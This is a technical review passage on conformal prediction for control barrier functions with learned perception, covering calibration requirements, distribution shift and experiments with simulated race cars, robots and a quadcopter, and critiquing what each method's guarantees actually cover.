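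The result of 10^−530 is only a lower bound. The proof counts every error above E as a failure of the whole run, even though the car moves at most a centimetre before the next reading can correct the command. A single bad reading can therefore cause a collision only when the car is already within a centimetre of a wall. In simulation, 93 of 100 runs stayed safe. The bound on each reading is tighter. Lindemann and colleagues note that, for continuously varying errors, conformal prediction covers at most 1 − α + 1/(k + 1) of new errors on average, which is 76% for α = 0.25 and 100 readings. Any coverage beyond that has to come from using the largest bound on the grid and adding the correction for gaps.

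Much of the problem comes from the allowance for movement, which the controller does not need in a straight corridor. Breeden and colleagues derive an allowance that depends on the second derivative of h, meaning how much ḣ can change during a hold, and is at most half as large as the one based on top speed. In the corridor, ḣ is the commanded sideways velocity, which stays constant during a hold, so this allowance is zero.

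The engineer could then use E alone as the margin. If the error is within E, the condition u_x ≥ −γ(p̂_x − E) limits the speed towards the left wall to γ times the true distance, so the car needs at least 1/γ seconds to get there. With γ = 1, the controller could hold each command for a full second, and a 30-second run would have 30 intervals instead of 4,243. A 75% guarantee would need α of about 0.0095 and at least 104 readings per grid point, and 0.82 metres of corridor would remain. The formal guarantee would be much stronger, but a bad reading would control the car for a whole second, in which it can cross most of the corridor, so the car would have less chance to recover from an error. At a corner, or for a vehicle that cannot change velocity instantly, the second derivative is generally not zero, so the margin would need the allowance again.

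### Calibrating whole runs instead

In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) score whole runs to avoid multiplying probabilities, as Waite and colleagues do when they verify a finished controller. The conformal bound on a run's largest error holds at all of the run's sampling times simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α, even if errors within the run depend on one another. A separate limit on how fast the error can grow extends the bound to the times between samples.

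Their estimator also has its own dynamics. In their example, a vehicle moves in a plane among round obstacles. The controller sets the vehicle's acceleration, and the sensor measures only its position. The estimator predicts position and velocity from the commands and corrects the position with each reading. The method can therefore handle velocity, which the 2023 method leaves out.

The controller uses a barrier-value function, which gives the smallest time-weighted safety margin that the vehicle can maintain for the rest of the run against the worst disturbance. Jahanshahi and Chen compute it in advance and account for the input limits, so a safe command exists wherever the function is smooth and its value is zero or positive. The computation uses a grid over the states, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

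With α = 0.05, 500 calibration runs gave an error bound of 0.0742 and a 95% guarantee for a 5-second run sampled every 0.02 seconds. Under the 2023 formula, a 95% guarantee over the same 250 intervals would need α of about 0.0002 and nearly 4,900 readings at every grid point, whereas calibrating on whole runs needs at least 19 runs. The guarantee covers only runs of the calibrated length, so a longer drive needs longer calibration runs or a smaller α for each part.

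The method also needs more knowledge of the system. Jahanshahi and Chen assume a known function from state to sensor reading, bounded noise, and a model of the estimator with valid constants, whereas Yang and colleagues allow an unknown sensor map and any noise distribution. Two constants in the 2026 example are smaller than its assumptions imply. The noise can reach a magnitude of 0.141, but the calculation uses 0.1315. The disturbance alone can change the velocity error at a rate of 0.141, but the calculation limits the growth of the whole error to 0.0146. The second discrepancy adds only about 0.01 to the error bound between samples, but the theorem does not strictly cover the example as published.

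Calibrating on whole runs also brings back closed-loop distribution shift. Jahanshahi and Chen address this by repeating the calibration until the bound stops changing. The shift is harmless in their example because the vehicle and the estimator receive the same command, so the command's effect cancels out of the error. This cancellation does not happen with a network that reads laser scans.

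## Testing the method and finding where it fails

Yang and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale race car. The car starts at a random point on a line across a corridor 15 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, drives down the corridor and turns a corner. Its scanner measures distance along 64 beams spread over 270 degrees, and the simulator adds exponential noise with parameter λ = 2/3 to each measurement. Exponential noise is never negative, so every measured distance is too long. The average error is 1.5 metres, the full width of the corridor, if λ is the distribution's rate, and 0.67 metres, almost half the width, if λ is its mean.

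A feedforward network, the simplest kind of neural network, estimates the car's position and heading from the 64 distances. The team trained it on 400,000 data points and kept another 12,500 for calibration. The nominal command comes from a PID controller, a standard feedback rule that steers the car back towards a planned path.

In 100 runs of 30 seconds each, with the earlier settings (α = 0.25, E = 0.34 and Δ = 0.35), the car stayed safe in 93% of runs. With an ordinary CBF filter, which treated the same network's estimates as exact, it stayed safe in 16% of runs. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are about 86–97% and 10–24%, so chance does not explain the difference.

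### What the comparison shows

The result is good evidence for having a margin, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of using conformal prediction to set it. A designer who had guessed a margin of 0.35 and updated the command equally often would have built the same controller and got the same 93%. Yang and colleagues tested no hand-chosen margins, so the experiment doesn't establish whether 0.35 was better than 0.2 or 0.5. Conformal prediction is useful because it sets the margin before any crashes occur. Testing that benefit would require repeating the calibration with different networks and kinds of noise, and checking whether the resulting margin is suitable each time.

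The 93% is also an observed rate that the theorem does not imply, because the guarantee for a 30-second run is practically zero. It does not measure how many cars finished the course, since a car that stops in the middle of the corridor counts as safe.

The team also checked the error bound directly. The 75% quantile of the estimation error during the runs was 0.32, slightly below the bound of 0.34, and they concluded that the bound holds in practice. However, this check pools errors from all the states the car visited, while the theorem applies to each state separately. For example, if 90% of readings came from the straight corridor, where 20% of errors exceeded the bound, and 10% came from the corner, where 60% did, then 24% of all errors would exceed the bound. That is under the 25% allowed, so the check would succeed even though the bound was badly wrong at the corner.

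A marginal guarantee also averages over calibration sets, so testing it requires more than one set. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues demonstrate such a test with a simple robot that must reach two places whose locations it can only estimate from noisy sensors. They drew fresh calibration data 500 times, computed a bound each time and tested it on one new reading. The target was 95%, and the bounds held in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of trials for calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 samples, respectively. The race car experiment has no comparable test.

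### Whether the calibration data could fill the grid

A calculation from the published numbers suggests that the calibration set is too small for the grid the theorem requires. With α = 0.25, each grid point needs at least three readings, so 12,500 readings are enough for about 4,170 points. The corridor's positions and headings fill a volume of 1.5 × 15 × 2π, or about 141. Balls of radius ϵ around 4,170 points can cover this volume only if ϵ is at least 0.2, and an ordinary cubic grid would need an ϵ of 0.28.

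If L_p L_q̂ is about 1, the correction for gaps is then at least about 0.4, which exceeds the published bound of 0.34 even before adding any error at the grid points. Restricting the headings to within 30 degrees of the corridor's direction would lower the minimum correction to about 0.22, but it would also exclude the turn. The bound would then leave only 0.12 for the network's error at the grid points, although a quarter of the errors during the runs were above 0.32.

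Yang and colleagues do not report their grid. Presumably they calibrated a smaller workspace or simplified the procedure. They also estimated the Lipschitz constants by sampling, which can underestimate them. The value of 0.34 may still describe the network's typical error well, but the published figures do not show that it bounds the error throughout the corridor. They list a calibration scheme that needs less data as future work.

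### When conditions change

Even a complete grid covers only the conditions in which the engineer collected the readings. If the scanner's window gets dirty, the noise changes. If someone leaves a box in the corridor, the sensor map changes, because the same position now produces a different scan. In either case, the old bound no longer applies. Statisticians call such a difference in conditions between calibration and use a distribution shift.

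Calibration requires known true states, which makes a shift between simulated and real data hard to avoid. Placing a real car at each of the 142,000 points of a 10-centimetre grid would take more than two weeks of continuous work at ten seconds per point, and would require a separate instrument to measure the car's true position. A simulator does this easily, but its scans differ from real ones. Lindemann and colleagues call the assumption of ground-truth calibration data limiting, unless precise state estimates or realistic simulators are available. They suggest robust conformal prediction to address the gap between simulator and reality.

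This method assumes that the new errors come from a distribution close to the old one. One way to measure closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If that distance is at most 0.1, a bound that covers 85% of the old errors covers at least 75% of the new ones. The engineer therefore takes a higher-ranked score from the same calibration data. With k scores and a shift of at most s, the formula in the survey reduces to a quantile level of

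(1 + 1/k)(1 − α + s).

Lindemann and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated F-16 aircraft. They used conformal prediction to bound how well a flight would meet its specification, given a forecast of the rest of the flight. They calibrated on 700 flights, then slightly changed the distribution of starting conditions, a shift they estimated at 0.129. The ordinary bound's coverage fell below the 80% target, while the robust bound's coverage exceeded it. By the formula above, the robust bound uses roughly the 93rd percentile of the scores instead of the 80th.

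The wider bound means a larger margin, which leaves a car in a corridor less room to drive. It also requires more data. With α = 0.25, a shift of 0.1 raises the minimum from three readings per grid point to six, and a shift of 0.2 raises it to 19. At a shift of 0.25, the bound becomes infinite.

In general, the bound is infinite whenever the shift is at least as large as α, which makes safety on long drives very hard to guarantee. A 75% guarantee over the published 30-second run needs an α of about 0.00007 per reading, so a shift that could add one bad reading in 10,000 would be too large for any finite bound. The engineer must also know a limit on the shift, and estimating one takes data from the new conditions. If those data include true states, calibrating again may be simpler.

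Adaptive conformal prediction, which the survey also describes, does not assume a limit on the shift. It raises the quantile level after each error above the bound and lowers it after each error within the bound. This works for forecasts of pedestrians, because a camera soon shows where they went. It does not work for estimates of a car's position if the true position is never measured, because there is then no way to check whether the last error was within the bound. The guarantee is also weaker, since it applies to the average over a long period, not to any particular moment.

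### A margin that grows with unfamiliarity

Yun and Azizan take another approach in ATOM-CBF, published in November 2025. They point out that the 2023 method and similar ones depend on bounds from familiar data. Their controller instead computes an uncertainty score for each reading and enlarges the margin when the reading looks unlike the training data. It doesn't need new true states or a limit on the shift, but it has no formal guarantee.

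ATOM-CBF was tested with two ways of computing the uncertainty score. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points, and the score is how much their outputs disagree. SCOD (Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection) uses a single trained network and measures how poorly a new input matches a stored summary of the training data. During calibration, ATOM-CBF discards readings with unusual scores, then finds the largest ratio of estimation error to uncertainty score among the rest. In use, it multiplies this ratio by the current reading's score to get the margin, which replaces the fixed error bound in the measurement-robust CBF condition.

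The first test used a simulated F1Tenth car, the same type of vehicle as in 2023, with a 1,080-beam scanner. The network estimated the distance and direction to a single obstacle. Yun and Azizan trained it on circles with radii of 0.1 to 0.5 metres and tested it on squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres, in 1,000 runs per filter:

| Filter | Obstacles | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided | Margin covered the direction error |
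|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | Circles | 100% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Ordinary CBF | New shapes | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | – |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | New shapes | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 54.4% |
| ATOM-CBF with ensemble | New shapes | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 99.99% |

Both versions prevented every collision, but the ensemble's margin was so large that the car usually got stuck. With SCOD, the car reached the goal in 96.1% of runs, but this depended on which calibration readings the team discarded. When they kept nearly all of them, the rate fell to 28.3%.

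The last column also matters for judging the 2023 experiment. The SCOD margin covered the error in direction only about half the time and the error in distance 20.6% of the time, yet no car crashed. An error generally causes a collision only if it is large, points in the dangerous direction and occurs near an obstacle. A controller can be safe in nearly every test while its error bound is wrong most of the time, so a high safety rate is weak evidence that the bound is valid.

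In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot used camera images to avoid an obstacle. The network had learned from clear, high-contrast scenes with a sphere. In those conditions, the robot collided in 2% of 100 trials with an ordinary CBF filter. In simulated fog, with a cube instead of the sphere, the collision rate rose to 97%. Both versions of ATOM-CBF reduced it to zero. But the robot had no goal to reach in this test, so it could succeed by standing still.

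Neither test included a fixed margin, such as the one from 2023, for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from adapting the margin and how much from having one at all. The method also depends on unfamiliar readings getting high uncertainty scores, as Yun and Azizan acknowledge. If an unfamiliar reading gets a low score, the margin stays small.

### When the margin changes the errors

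*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, June 2026), which Lindemann co-authored, addresses closed-loop distribution shift, which the controller causes. The controller in this paper has access to the true state but uses an inaccurate model of how the machine moves. (A CLF, or control Lyapunov function, is the counterpart of a CBF for bringing a system to a target and keeping it there.) Conformal prediction bounds the largest model error during a run, and the controller keeps a margin r to cover it. The engineer calculates r from the model error, but using r changes that error.

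They give an example in which this circularity removes all safety. The state is a single number x that starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. In the model, a command u changes x at the rate u, but x actually changes at the rate −(1 + x)u, in the opposite direction. During calibration the controller always commands −0.3, so x rises and every run is safe. The 90% bound on the model error over two-second runs is about 1.34.

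With this margin and β(h) = 0.5h, a CBF filter commands at least 0.84 throughout the starting range. In the model, this pushes x safely upwards, but in the real system x falls below zero in every run. The model error is at least 1.68 from the start, so the bound of 1.34 never holds. The example is extreme because the model has the direction of the command's effect wrong, so a larger margin would only make the controller push harder in the wrong direction. It still proves that safe calibration runs are not enough.

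The remedy is to change the margin in steps and allow for the effect of each change. The engineer runs the current controller with margin r, computes a conformal bound q from those runs, and chooses a new margin r′ that satisfies

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

The constant κ limits how much the largest model error in a run can change for each unit of change in the margin. For example, if r = 2, q = 1 and κ = 0.3, the smallest valid new margin is about 1.23. The 0.23 above q covers any increase in model error that the new controller might cause. With high probability over the calibration data, each new controller then has at least the promised chance of a safe run. If κ is below one third, the margins also settle near a stable value, within an error caused by the limited sample.

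κ is hard to find. Its value under the general formula grows exponentially with the length of the run, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating part of it from data. Their three case studies use values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and only 0.3 meets the condition for convergence.

The case study with κ = 0.3 is a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles. The target was to cover the model error in 90% of runs, and the team evaluated each method on 500 runs after 20 rounds:

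| Method | Final margin | Runs with model error covered | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | – | 26.2% |
| Calibrate once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate without allowing for the change | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Iterative method | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

Only the iterative method reached the target, but all three margins prevented every collision. As with ATOM-CBF, the machine stayed safe even when the bound was invalid. In the pendulum study, the iterative method also had no practical advantage over a single calibration. The controller met the stability requirement in every run with any of the three margins, compared with 36% of runs without a margin.

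In the last study, a simulated quadcopter flew among columns. A large margin made it brake sharply, which increased the model error. A single calibration produced too large a margin, and the quadcopter got stuck on the way to its goal. The iterative method produced a margin that let it pass safely. In these experiments, ignoring the shift mainly reduced coverage or progress, and it compromised safety only in the constructed example.

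### Which shifts the 2023 grid can handle

The grid method's bound stays valid when a new controller changes how often the car visits each state in the workspace, and the engineer does not need to know κ for this. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write that earlier work on conformal prediction in control, including the 2023 perception paper, requires exchangeable data and does not apply under distribution shift, but their claim is too broad for the grid method.

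The criticism is correct when the noise, the surroundings or the sensor changes, and for states outside the workspace. It also applies if a reading depends on more than the car's position and heading. For example, if a scanner takes a tenth of a second per sweep, a car moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres in that time, which distorts the scan. Calibration readings from a stationary car would not show this error. A controller that drives faster would increase it, and the circular dependence would return.

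The iterative method does not yet solve this for perception. Its analysis assumes that all randomness comes from the starting state, so it leaves out sensor noise. An engineer would also need a value of κ for a network that takes laser scans as input, even though those scans jump at corners.

Lindemann and colleagues call controllers with end-to-end safety guarantees, from the sensor reading to the machine's motion, "a challenging and open problem". For further work they suggest, among other things, finding perception error bounds that need less data and handling the distribution shift that arises when a controller depends on the bound.
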